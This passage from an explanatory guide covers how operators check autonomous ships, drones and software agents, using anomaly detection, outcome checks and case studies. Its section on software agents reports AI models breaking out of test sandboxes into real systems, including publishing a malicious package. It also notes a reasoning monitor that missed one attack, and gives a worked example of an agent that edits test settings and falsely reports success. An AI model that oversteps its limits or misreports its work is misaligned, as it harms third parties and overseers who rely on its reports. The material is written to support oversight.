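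Finishing early is suspicious too. The survey line takes twenty minutes, so a boat that reports finishing it after twelve has skipped part of it or has a false position. If a software agent's tests usually take eight minutes and it reports them done in three seconds, it probably didn't run them.

*Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) reports that fixed limits were still the most widely used method in aerospace, because they take little computation, apply to almost anything and are easy to understand. But experts have to set and update limits for a spacecraft's thousands of telemetry channels (streams of readings such as a voltage or a temperature). Limits also miss a normal value at the wrong time, like the 8 watts at 10:05. Of the 105 spacecraft anomalies that Hundman and colleagues collected, 43 were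 of this type.

### NASA's forecasting models

Hundman and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory trained a small neural network for each telemetry channel to predict that channel's next values. They used data from SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture, and from the Mars rover Curiosity. The method is eight years old, but researchers still use it as a baseline.

The network forecasts the next value from the channel's last 250 values and the commands that operators sent to the spacecraft, which indicate what the spacecraft is supposed to be doing. If those commands included one to turn on the sonar, the network would forecast 40 watts, and a reading of 8 would produce a large error. The software then smooths the sizes of the errors over time, because a sudden but normal change often causes a brief spike in error.

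Next it chooses a threshold. The errors did not follow a normal distribution in any channel, so the chi-square threshold used for position residuals would not have suited them. The software instead tries thresholds between 2.5 and 10 standard deviations above the average error and gives each a score:

score = (fall in mean ÷ mean + fall in spread ÷ spread) ÷ (n + s²)

Here n is the number of errors above the threshold, and s is the number of separate runs they form. The falls are the decreases in the mean and standard deviation when the software removes those errors. Suppose 100 errors have a mean of 1.08 and a standard deviation of 0.59, and removing the two largest lowers these to 1.00 and 0.20. The top of the fraction is 0.07 + 0.66, or about 0.74. If the two errors are next to each other, the score is 0.74 / 3, or 0.25. If they are hours apart, it is 0.74 / 6, or 0.12. The formula therefore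 gives a higher score to a threshold that picks out one clear episode than to one that produces scattered alarms.

The last step, called pruning, discards alarms whose errors are only slightly larger than ordinary ones. In one example, the two largest error peaks were 0.0140 and 0.0107, and the largest ordinary error, below the threshold, was 0.0099. The error drops 23 per cent from the first peak to the second, but only 7 per cent from the second peak to that largest ordinary error. With a minimum drop of 10 per cent, the software keeps the first alarm and discards the second.

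The method found 80 per cent of the real anomalies (its recall), and 87.5 per cent of its alarms were real (its precision). Without pruning, recall was 85 per cent but precision only 49 per cent. The method found 90 per cent of the anomalies that good limits would probably have caught, and 69 per cent of those that depended on context. It did worse on Curiosity than on the satellite, partly because the rover did things that were not in the short training data.

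These figures make the method look better than it would in routine use, because the researchers tested only about five days around each known anomaly, on channels that had one, which left little normal data in which to raise a false alarm. They also ran a pilot on more than 700 SMAP channels, starting in October 2017. It found several confirmed anomalies, but false alarms kept it from becoming a central part of the engineers' work. Across 700 channels, even one false alarm per channel every hundred days would come to seven a day.

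### ESA's benchmark

*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) presents a much harder test. It includes real telemetry from three missions and uses two of them, with more than 700 million readings each, for the comparison. Spacecraft engineers and machine learning specialists marked the unusual events by hand.

Most of the marked events are what the engineers classed as "rare nominal events" rather than anomalies. These are unusual but planned, such as manoeuvres, calibrations and resets. Mission 2 has 31 anomalies and 613 of these planned events, so fewer than 5 per cent of the alarms from a perfect detector of unusual behaviour would be about real anomalies. A reset counts as an anomaly only if no operator commanded it, but the telemetry can look the same either way, so an operator has to check the record of commands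 to tell the difference. None of the algorithms in the original comparison could make this distinction, and none accurately picked out the nine real anomalies in the Mission 2 test data.

Mission 1 is closer to what most operators face, with 118 anomalies and 78 planned events over 14 years, or about 14 a year in total. The table gives published results for all of the mission's monitored channels and estimates what an operator would see in an average year. The estimates are rough because the events come in clusters and the teams did not all divide the data in the same way.

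| Method | Precision | Recall | Alarms a year | Real events found, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's method, adapted, with pruning (Kotowski and colleagues) | 5% | 87% | About 240 | 12 |
| ECOD, a statistical method that needs no marked examples (Nguyen and colleagues) | 8% | 43% | About 80 | 6 |
| Graph attention network, trained on marked examples (Nguyen and colleagues) | 83% | 63% | About 11 | 9 |
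| Monthly retraining without marked examples (Alcarria and colleagues) | 85% | 41% | About 7 | 6 |

The number of channels monitored strongly affects detection performance. On six selected Mission 1 channels, the adapted NASA method reached a precision of 99.9 per cent, but its recall was only 42 per cent. Every extra channel adds another chance of a false alarm, and a disturbance in one channel tends to spread to connected channels.

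Later work cut the false alarms sharply. The best result in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) came from a network that learns which channels affect one another. It did well only when it had all the channels, and on the six-channel set it found about 1 per cent of events. It was also trained on seven years of labelled telemetry, which no new vehicle has.

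*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes software that trains each month on the month before, so it can start work in a mission's second month. It missed more than half of the Mission 1 events. On Mission 2 its precision was 72 per cent and its recall 62 per cent, but it also flagged about a fifth of all normal readings. Precision counts whole alarms, so a false alarm that lasts for days lowers it little more than one that lasts a minute. Training on the previous month is also a drawback for checking a task, because if a sensor stays off for the whole of May, the June model will treat that as normal.

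Scores on familiar data also tend to be too high. Alcarria and colleagues cite an industrial system from 2025 with an F0.5 score of 0.88 on Mission 2 but only 0.42 on Mission 1. F0.5 combines precision and recall, giving more weight to precision. In a public contest on Mission 1 data, the system described in *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) came first with 0.931 on the part of the test data whose scores contestants could see as they worked. On the larger hidden part it scored 0.853 and came third. The contest also counted planned events as correct detections, so a high score there doesn't mean a program can recognise a fault.

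*Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection for Safe Autonomous Ship Operations* (Murray, Bellingmo and colleagues, 2023) describes neural networks trained on a year of AIS tracks from the Oslo fjord to warn operators at a remote operations centre in Horten, Norway, about odd behaviour by nearby ships. The networks compress and rebuild ten minutes of a ship's track, and a track they rebuild badly counts as unusual. The best network flagged many ships that were simply picking up a pilot. Because the researchers set the threshold at the worst 1 per cent of the training tracks, and each ship produces a new ten-minute track every minute, the network would flag each ship about once every 100 minutes even if every ship behaved well.

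An operator of a small fleet should start with limits tied to the plan, which cost little and give few false alarms. Learned models are worth adding where there are too many channels to set limits by hand, provided the software checks their alarms against the command log before showing them to a person. Neither method can establish that the job is done, because a system can produce normal readings all day and still deliver the wrong result.

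### Evidence of the result

The most direct check is to look at what the task was meant to change. A delivery drone's telemetry can show that its latch opened over the right address, but the parcel may have landed on the roof. A photograph from the drone is better evidence, although it comes from the same machine and could be an old one. Confirmation from the recipient is better still, especially if it requires a code that the operator gives to the recipient but never to the drone, so that the drone can't produce the confirmation itself.

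A crew in a harbour launch can check the survey boat's depths by measuring a few points with a weighted line. The crew should choose the points after the boat has finished and find them from landmarks or by radar. On a sloping seabed, this check also exposes a false position, because the boat's depths will differ from the crew's.

Checking everything is often too expensive, so operators have to sample. If a fraction f of the results are bad, the probability that n randomly chosen checks all pass is:

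(1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose 5 per cent of a day's parcels go astray while the drones report success. If the operator calls ten recipients, there is a 60 per cent chance that all ten have their parcel. With 45 calls, the chance that every recipient has theirs falls to 10 per cent. Occasional sampling will therefore find a common fault but not a rare one, so the few tasks in which one failure would be serious need a check every time. The operator must also pick the sample, because a system that chooses which deliveries to photograph could leave out the failed ones.

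### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a person driving a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned a report on the collision and the company's response from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and filed it with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes.

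Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises Exponent's findings. The taxi could not have predicted the accident. It slowed slightly just before it hit the woman, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. She had fallen out of view of the lidar it used to detect objects, and its software classified the impact as a side collision. The taxi was supposed to stay where it was after a frontal collision but clear the road after a side collision, so it drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 miles per hour with the woman trapped underneath. Fox Business also notes that the taxi failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

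The taxi was still working, but it carried out a manoeuvre suited to a different kind of accident. A log entry such as "side collision, pulled over" would have looked like a routine success.

The first evidence Cruise received was also incomplete. According to The Autopian's timeline, the taxi sent the company a 14-second video three minutes after the collision. The video showed the impact but ended before the taxi moved on. A longer recording, 45 seconds from nine views, clearly showed the dragging, so the omission came from the choice of clip. Photographs from the scene also showed that the taxi had moved after the impact. By the next morning Cruise's leaders knew what had happened, and the company had told more than 100 employees.

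That day Cruise briefed several government bodies. Its staff did not mention the dragging in the first meetings with the main regulators. They planned to play the long video and answer questions about it, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that their taxi had hit the woman first, and they told everybody that the Nissan had. This was true, but the regulators most needed to know about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

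Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging. The firm had full access to the company's records and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but no regulators. It could not determine from computer records which video the department had seen.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. On 7 November Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said that the taxi would have stayed still with the update. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher, writes that Cruise removed many of its leaders and cut 24 per cent of its workforce. By January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company faced a possible fine of $1.5 million in California, where it had offered to pay $75,000.

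The taxi covered 20 feet in about two seconds at 7.7 miles per hour, so no remote supervisor could have stopped it. Checking the outcome still mattered because other vehicles were running the same software. After every collision, an operator can require a person to watch the full recording, up to the point where the vehicle is parked and switched off, before the rest of the fleet continues driving.

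### What software agents report

Software agents usually finish a job with a written summary, which is often the only part anyone reads. The summary can leave out a failed step, and an operator who relies on it has no independent evidence that every step succeeded.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had gone far outside their tasks, escaping from an isolated test environment and entering the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident that gives a model a hard or impossible task and measures whether it exceeds its limits. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits in 48 per cent of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none.

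The disclosure prompted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. On 23 July, staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the next day they found three break-ins at real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Two of the organisations had not noticed, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

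| Departure | Who noticed it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | Anthropic | Search of old test runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it | PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour; Anthropic found the cause in July | Automatic removal, then the search |
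| An internal research model broke into a company's application | The model, which stopped when it realised the target was real; later Anthropic | The model's own reasoning, then the search |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January | Anthropic, in August | Staff were gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator |
| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in a separate government test | The UK AI Security Institute | Its own testing |

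The last case comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in because the AI agent running it overlooked some of the records. A wider search then covered about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

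None of the agents tried to hide what it did. The evidence was in the records for up to seven months, but nobody looked at it. A limit of zero outside connections would have been enough, because a sealed test environment should make none and a firewall can count them. Anthropic itself wrote that checking the internet paths beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped.

The agents' explanations were poor evidence of what they believed. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, which their written reasoning repeatedly stated. In its September assessment, it withdrew that account and wrote that it should not have relied only on what the model said it believed. Anthropic had re-run Mythos 5 from points partway through its task, with clearer signs that the targets were real. The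 model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the same reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught all the cases. The researchers also showed individual results from the attack to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier reasoning, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. A reviewer, human or software, should therefore look at the raw results before reading the agent's account of them.

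It is better to check the state of the world, or a log the agent has no permission to change, than the agent's summary. Even such a log may show only that the agent gave an order. For example, a mail server's log can show that a message went out, but only the recipient can confirm that it arrived.

### A task report checked line by line

Suppose a ferry company's website rejects bookings for 29 February. The company assigns a software agent to fix the booking program, update the website and tell the ticket office. The agent may change only the file that contains the fault. When it finishes, it writes a five-line report, and the operator checks each line against something the agent does not control.

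| The agent's report | Evidence the operator checks | What it shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I changed one file." | The code server's list of changed files | Two files changed; the second is the test settings | False, and outside the agent's limits |
| "All 212 tests pass." | A separate computer runs the tests with the original settings | There are 215 tests; 212 pass and 3 refund tests fail | True but misleading |
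| "I updated the website at 14:05." | The web server's log and the version now running | The server refused the update at 14:05; the old version is still running | False |
| "Customers can book for 29 February." | The operator tries to make a booking on the public website | The website rejects it | False |
| "I told the ticket office." | A call to the ticket office | The message arrived at 14:07 | True |

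The agent's report is convincing when read on its own because each line fits the one before it. The lines fit because they all come from the agent, which may have sent the update, ignored the refusal and concluded that bookings must now work.

The operator also compares the firewall's log with the agent's limits, because the report can't be relied on to list actions that broke them. The log shows connections only to the company's code, web and mail servers, all of which the limits allow.

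If there is time for only one check, it should be the test booking, which takes a minute, needs no technical knowledge and fails if anything went wrong on the way to the customer. But if somebody then gave the agent permission to update the website, the test booking would succeed and the original complaint would be settled, while customers would start to have trouble with refunds, which only running the tests with the original settings would reveal.

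## From alert to decision

When an alert goes off, the operator usually has two pieces of evidence that disagree and must act before knowing which is wrong. Suppose the survey boat reports at 10:12 that it is 2 metres north of its line, while the harbour radar puts it 90 metres south. The sandbank starts 200 metres south of the line. Either the GNSS position is false or the radar has picked up something else. The operator can work through the disagreement in four steps:

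1. Gain time by slowing, holding or moving away from danger.
2. Find a source that doesn't depend on either side of the disagreement.
3. Work out which explanation fits.
4. Accept what the boat is doing, correct it or take control.

### Gaining time and finding another source

If the radar is right, the boat is 110 metres from the sandbank. Allowing 15 metres for radar error, it could get there in about 47 seconds if it turned straight south. The operator needs 30 seconds to send a command and the boat needs 5 to stop, so there is no time to investigate first.

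Steering due north by gyrocompass is better than commanding the boat to hold position. The boat holds position by GNSS, so if the false position is still sliding north, the boat will move south to compensate. Steering by gyrocompass needs no position, and the water to the north is clear. At 1 metre per second against a southward current of 0.25 metres per second, the boat gains 90 metres in two minutes. If the report turns out to be correct, the boat loses a few minutes of surveying.

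Other systems have different safe actions. A ship that stops in a traffic lane endangers other ships, so it may be safer to slow down and keep further from land. A fixed-wing drone can't stop, but it can circle. Pausing a software agent does almost no harm unless it is halfway through changing a database.

The operator then needs a third source. The AIS map only repeats the GNSS position, but the echo sounder uses neither GNSS nor the harbour radar. The seabed rises at 1 in 50 towards the sandbank, so a boat 90 metres south of the line should have 1.8 metres less water under it, more than three times the uncertainty of the depth check. If the soundings from 10:12 are 1.8 metres shallower than the depth on the line, the radar position is right. If they match that depth, the radar has probably picked up another vessel.

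When there is no third source, the operator should act on whichever position is closer to danger until better evidence arrives. The Swedish rescue centre did roughly this when it treated the Marco Polo as aground although the master insisted it was afloat.

### Sorting the explanations

Each explanation implies something that the operator can look for.

| Explanation | What the operator should find | Usual response |
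|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | A message from the boat, a visible reason such as another vessel, and a radar position that agrees with the report | Accept, and check that the boat returns to its line |
| Sensor fault | One sensor at odds with the others, while nearby vessels report normal positions | Correct, by switching to a sensor that an outside source confirms |
| Deception | The same false position on a spare receiver, and often odd positions from nearby vessels | Take control and steer without GNSS |
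| Wrong belief | A correct position but a manoeuvre that doesn't suit what the camera shows | Override the manoeuvre, and check other vehicles with the same software |
| Monitor fault | Outside sources that confirm the boat's report, or simultaneous alerts from unrelated vehicles | Accept the boat's position, repair the monitor and check by another method meanwhile |

The permitted change is the easiest explanation to accept, so it must account for the whole discrepancy. If the boat moved 60 metres to pass a fishing vessel, its report and the radar should both show a 60-metre move. Any remaining gap between them needs another explanation.

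Operators may also be tempted to blame an alert on a monitor fault, especially in a centre where the software often malfunctions. The shore operator who dismissed the Rosco Poplar's alerts decided the monitor was at fault before calling the ship. An operator should look for evidence of a monitor fault, such as a wrong clock or an old version of the plan, just as for any other fault.

Accepting means leaving the boat alone and recording why. It is reasonable only when an independent source confirms the position and the boat is within its mission limits. Correcting means changing one thing, such as the receiver in use, while the boat stays under autonomous control. This works if the operator knows the cause and the correction doesn't rely on the suspect part. In all other cases the operator should take control.

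A deadline in the mission plan helps keep an investigation from running until it is too late to act. For example, the plan could have the operator take control if no explanation is confirmed within five minutes of the alert.

In the example, the soundings support the radar, the boat's spare receiver shows the same false position, and a nearby launch reports a position on dry land. The operator concludes that someone is interfering with GNSS and brings the boat in with heading orders, following it on the radar. The operator also marks every sounding taken since the radar last agreed with the boat's reported position, because those depths may be correct but recorded at the wrong positions.

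### When the link fails

A vehicle that loses its link can only do what its operators prepared it to do. Under the IMO's MASS Code, operators should define the response in advance and be able to test it. Depending on the risk, a ship should have more than one independent fallback state.

The plan should give a fallback for each part of the route, because stopping is not always the best one. In mid-ocean with no other ships nearby, a ship may be safest if it continues. In a narrow channel, it may need to get out of the way of traffic before it stops.

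If the survey boat falls silent for longer than the plan allows, its fallback should be to stop and hold position, and the operator can check on the harbour radar whether it has. If it is still moving, the operator warns the port and sends a launch. Without radar, the operator has to assume the boat is still moving. After three minutes at 2 metres per second, with the current behind it, the boat could be up to about 400 metres from its last known position. When the link returns, the operator should check the boat's position against an outside source before letting it resume.

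The fallback may itself need the sensor that the operator suspects.

| Fallback | What it needs | If GNSS is false |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | GNSS | The boat follows the false position |
| Return to base | GNSS | The boat does the same over a longer distance |
| Hold a heading at low speed | Gyrocompass | The boat drifts with wind and current |
| Stop the engine | Nothing | A 0.25 m/s current carries the boat 200 metres in 13 minutes |
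| Anchor | Shallow water and a seabed that holds the anchor | The boat swings around the anchor |

Anchoring suits the survey boat best. The MASS Code also calls for anchors that a ship can drop by itself or on remote command in a fallback state. But the boat will use this fallback only if GNSS has been flagged as doubtful. Its software can change the fallback setting to anchoring when a spoofing check fails. If the software detects no problem, only the operator can change the setting, and only while the link still works. An operator who starts to doubt the position should therefore set the fallback to anchoring immediately.

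A fallback can also protect equipment at the expense of the whole vessel. In March 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all propulsion in a storm off Norway with 1,373 people aboard. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, reconstructed the probable sequence from an interim investigation report and other published accounts. The diesel generators were low on lubricating oil, and automatic protection shut them down to prevent damage. The crew could not postpone the shutdown, although sheltered water was only half an hour away. The ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restarted the generators. Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to keep the engines running and accept the damage.

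### Why operators dismiss true alerts

Operators who dismiss alerts are usually right. Consider a centre that supervises ten vessels, each with one false alarm a month. Together they produce one every three days. If a real departure happens once in 1,000 vessel-days, the centre has one every 100 days. Over those 100 days it gets about 33 false alarms and, if the alarm misses nothing, one real one:

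1 ÷ (33.3 + 1) = 0.029, or about 3 per cent

A larger fleet produces more alerts, but the same share of them are real. If five operators divide the work equally, each gets a real alert about once every 500 days. An operator who dismisses every alert will be right 97 per cent of the time and may work for more than a year before learning that this is a mistake.

The 3 per cent is a poor reason to ignore an alert if checking is cheap. At five minutes a check, the centre spends just under three hours on alerts for each real departure it finds. Suppose, as before, that the harbour radar gives the wrong answer 1 time in 20, whether the report is true or false. If it contradicts the report, the chance of a real departure becomes:

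(0.029 × 0.95) ÷ (0.029 × 0.95 + 0.971 × 0.05) = 0.36

If a second independent check of the same quality also contradicts the report, the chance that the report is wrong rises to over 90 per cent. If the radar supports the report instead, that chance falls to about 1 in 640, and the operator can reasonably accept the position.

Raising the alarm threshold would increase the share of real alerts, but it would also miss more small errors. Several other changes avoid this:

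- A better estimate of the current cuts false alarms at the same alarm distance.
- Software can run the radar check before it shows the alert. About 36 per cent of the alerts that radar confirms will then be real. The software should put the others on a list that somebody reviews within the hour, because 1 real departure in 20 will be among them.
- Software can match alerts against the log of commands and permitted changes.
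- The display can show how common real departures are in the area. Where interference causes one in every 50 vessel-days, about 38 per cent of the same alerts are real.

Duplicate alerts add to the problem. Under the MASS Code, a situation that needs attention should produce only one alert where practicable, and the alert should give enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose an action.

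Alarms that clear themselves are particularly easy to dismiss. Between five and nine on the morning of the blackout, the Viking Sky's generators gave 18 low-oil alarms. Crew in the engine control room acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. The next oil alarm came at 13:37, and the ship lost all power at 13:58. Software can count recurring alarms and raise a separate alert for the pattern.

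### Mars Climate Orbiter

The navigators of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter saw for months that their numbers didn't agree, though there was no dramatic alarm. They still hadn't explained the discrepancy when the spacecraft was lost on 23 September 1999. NASA's mishap investigation board traced the loss to a mistake in units.

The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and fired small thrusters whenever the wheels spun too fast. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly, so the navigators had to include that push when they calculated the path. Software on the ground reported each push in pound-seconds, but the navigation software expected newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' calculations underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45.

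The firings also happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The spacecraft had a solar array on only one side, so sunlight pushing on it turned the spacecraft. Engineers had dropped a planned daily flip that would have cancelled this effect, but they did not tell the navigators.

For the first four months of the flight, format errors made the thruster files unusable. The navigators began using them in April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that the files understated the effect of the firings. It was hard to find out by how much, because they measured the spacecraft's speed from the frequency shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from the Earth, and most of the thrusters' push was sideways.

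The navigators had other evidence. They calculated the path in three ways, and the solution that used only the frequency shift consistently put the spacecraft closer to Mars than the other two did. The spacecraft's own software also calculated the effect of each firing, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth. The navigators learned this only long after launch. The board thought that an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the mistake.

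The predicted height of the first pass over Mars fell as the spacecraft approached.

| When | Predicted lowest height |
|---|---|
| Plan for the final course correction, 8 September | 226 km |
| Week after the correction on 15 September | 150 to 170 km |
| About an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Recalculated after the loss, in correct units | 57 km |

The spacecraft could survive down to about 80 kilometres, so the last prediction before arrival seemed to leave a margin of 30 kilometres. But the previous revision had lowered the estimate by 40 to 60 kilometres. When successive estimates all move in the same direction, the model probably contains a steady error, and the next estimate may well move the same way. The navigators could have concluded this without knowing that the error came from mismatched units.

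The navigators reported the discrepancies informally by e-mail instead of using the project's formal anomaly procedure. Some team members did not know what the procedure was for. The operations team was running three Mars missions at once, and only the navigation team leader and one navigator were handling the orbiter's approach.

Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit but did not carry it out. Nobody had completed the analysis and tests for it, or set criteria for when to use it. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies. The team found the mistake two days later.

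NASA JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* quotes Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, as saying "The problem here was not the error" and blaming the checks that should have caught it. The investigation board knew in hindsight which of many small discrepancies mattered. Still, a formal record would have assigned this discrepancy to someone and kept it open until somebody explained it. The board recommended that for the next lander, whoever raises a concern should stay involved until the team formally closes it.

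The case also shows that explanations can overlap, because the ground software was faulty and the spacecraft really was off its planned path. An operator who finds a monitor fault therefore still has to check where the vehicle is.

### Should people look for silent departures?

BOAUT, a Swedish research project on autonomous vessels, tested how practitioners deal with such problems. Eight practitioners each spent two to three hours working through ten scenarios. They tended to explain away unexpected course changes and were slow to suspect a fault inside the ship. BOAUT leaves silent departures to automatic monitoring.

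A study of eight people in prepared scenarios can show that a mistake happens, but not how often it would happen in a working centre. The habit may also come from experience with crewed ships, where someone on the bridge normally chooses each change of course. Training with autonomous vessels might reduce it.

For *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems* (2022), project researchers Asplund and Ulfvengren interviewed operators from Sweden's maritime and transport administrations, who thought aloud as they worked. Asplund and Ulfvengren recommend that later studies of this kind use more flexible scenarios and put less emphasis on realism.

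There is a good case for relying on software to detect silent departures. Officers on the Royal Majesty, the Marco Polo and the Rosco Poplar all had evidence against their displays and explained it away, much as BOAUT's participants did. Porathe points out that people are poor at monitoring automation that works well. Software can keep comparing two positions every few seconds, even when no one suspects a problem.

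Accident investigators have often faulted crews for not cross-checking, as the NTSB did after the Royal Majesty's grounding. Automatic checks also failed on the Royal Majesty and the Rosco Poplar, because they had the same error as the display. A person can notice a lighthouse in the wrong place even if no programmer thought to write a check for it.

Asplund and Ulfvengren's own argument gives this side some support. They reason that if an autonomous ship can't reach a safe state by itself, its engineers either overlooked the hazard or misunderstood it. The engineers who build the automatic monitor may miss or misunderstand the same hazard. The researchers propose closer contact between developers and operators, so that engineers learn about difficulties they didn't foresee.

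Investigators can fault alerting systems as well as people. After the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with a tanker in 2018, the investigators' first report criticised the shore traffic centre's automatic plotting, warning and alarm functions, according to *Autonomous vessels need to be more afraid of maritime accidents* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2024).

Much of the disagreement depends on how often someone has to check. If a radar fix takes an operator three minutes, hourly checks on six ships take 18 minutes of each hour, which is manageable. The survey boat needs a check every two minutes near the sandbank, so one person could not keep up with even that boat. Software has to make the frequent comparisons, using sources that don't share the vessel's inputs. People should still make occasional checks by a different method. Taking a fix at a set time and writing down the result is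 easier to do well than watching a display in case something is wrong.

### Several vehicles and the time to take over

The usual economic case for remote operation is that one person can supervise several vessels. Porathe describes plans from MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed ships, in which one operator would monitor six vessels on the open ocean, fewer in complex waters, and probably only one during mooring. These were planning assumptions, so they are weak evidence that a person can supervise six ships safely.

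At the alert rates above, an operator with ten vessels rarely gets two unrelated alerts at once. But a storm, a network failure or GNSS interference can affect all ten together. If the operator spends five minutes on each vessel, the last one waits 45 minutes. If its position is drifting at half a metre per second, it will be 1,350 metres further out by then. A centre therefore needs enough people for the worst shared event, or a way to call them in quickly. Under the MASS Code, operators should be able to pass the alerts for selected ships to another workstation, and an abnormal situation that affects several ships should count as an alarm.

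An operator also needs time to take over. Porathe asks whether this is six seconds or six minutes, and says there is no precise answer. An officer who has been following the situation from the bridge may be ready within seconds, while someone ashore who has been busy with another vessel is more likely to need minutes.

This undermines the corridor calculated for the survey boat, which allowed the operator 30 seconds to understand the alarm and send a command. If the operator takes three minutes instead, the total delay rises from 65 seconds to 215, and the boat can travel 430 metres. That is more than twice the distance to the sandbank, so no corridor width would work. The boat would need an operator who watches only that boat, or the ability to stop by itself. A ship at 15 knots would travel 2.3 kilometres during a five-minute delay.

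Zhuoyue Zhang, Haitong Xu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 studies on making ship automation understandable to its operators. They found that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when the operator has the least time to understand the situation.

Porathe proposes that operators work at scheduled readiness levels, each with a maximum response time, and that the ship adjust its behaviour to the current level. A ship whose operator needs five minutes to respond would send an alert earlier than one whose operator is already watching. When an alert comes, a single screen would show the type of problem, the weather, the ship's analysis, its proposed action and the time left before it acts. He insists that the automation should never disengage and leave the ship to an unprepared operator.

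Such a screen speeds up a handover, but it may mislead if the ship's position is false, because the analysis comes from the same software. It should include at least one item from another source, such as the shore radar picture. Handovers between people carry a similar risk, as the Marco Polo's change of watch showed. The outgoing operator should list every unexplained discrepancy, even if the alarm has cleared.

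### What the MASS Code asks of the person in charge

Under the voluntary code that IMO adopted in May 2026, everyone responsible for operating an autonomous ship, aboard or ashore, should be able to understand what its systems report, supervise them, verify their decisions where appropriate and intervene. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take over. The code doesn't quantify this, so each national administration has to judge what is enough when it approves a ship.

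Operators should have a simple, immediate way to override the navigation system. It should work independently of that system, because a command that passes through a faulty navigation computer may have no effect. Even with such an override, operators could need minutes to understand the situation well enough to give a sensible command.

Only one master should be responsible for the ship at a time, but the role can pass to another master during the voyage. The master should be aboard if anyone else is. Before taking responsibility, a new master should have enough time and information to become familiar with the ship and its situation.

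A centre that operates several ships should have a separate staffing document for each ship and an approved plan for dividing watches and other tasks. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the assumptions behind its approval. The number of ships per operator is therefore decided case by case, as part of each approval.

In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Da Luz warns that a company can name a master who lacks the information, time or authority to do the job. He calls this a capability gap. The code also leaves legal liability open. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, written for the ship certification company DNV, Kasimatis lists the division of responsibility between ship, master and remote operations centre among the unresolved questions. IMO plans a trial phase to collect evidence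 before it develops the mandatory version, and it scheduled work on the framework for December 2026.

Under the code, ships should have independent means of detecting a fire and confirming it, but the provisions on following a route have no equivalent for checking position. The navigation system should continuously monitor the ship's progress against the voyage plan, but if its position data is false, the ship can appear to be on route when it isn't. Administrations can still require an independent position check, because they approve each ship on the basis of a risk assessment.

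## Testing the monitoring before relying on it

An alarm that stays silent may mean that nothing is wrong or that the alarm doesn't work. The Royal Majesty's position alarm stayed silent until the ship ran aground. Real departures are too rare to show whether an alarm works, and recordings of them seldom include the true position. Raymaker and colleagues could not measure how many spoofing events their software missed, because nobody knows where all the ships really were. Operators therefore have to create test departures and check whether anyone notices them.

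### Errors to insert

Five kinds of error cover most of the failures described so far. The examples are for the survey boat.

| Error | How to create it | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Move the reported position 300 m in one step | The residual test |
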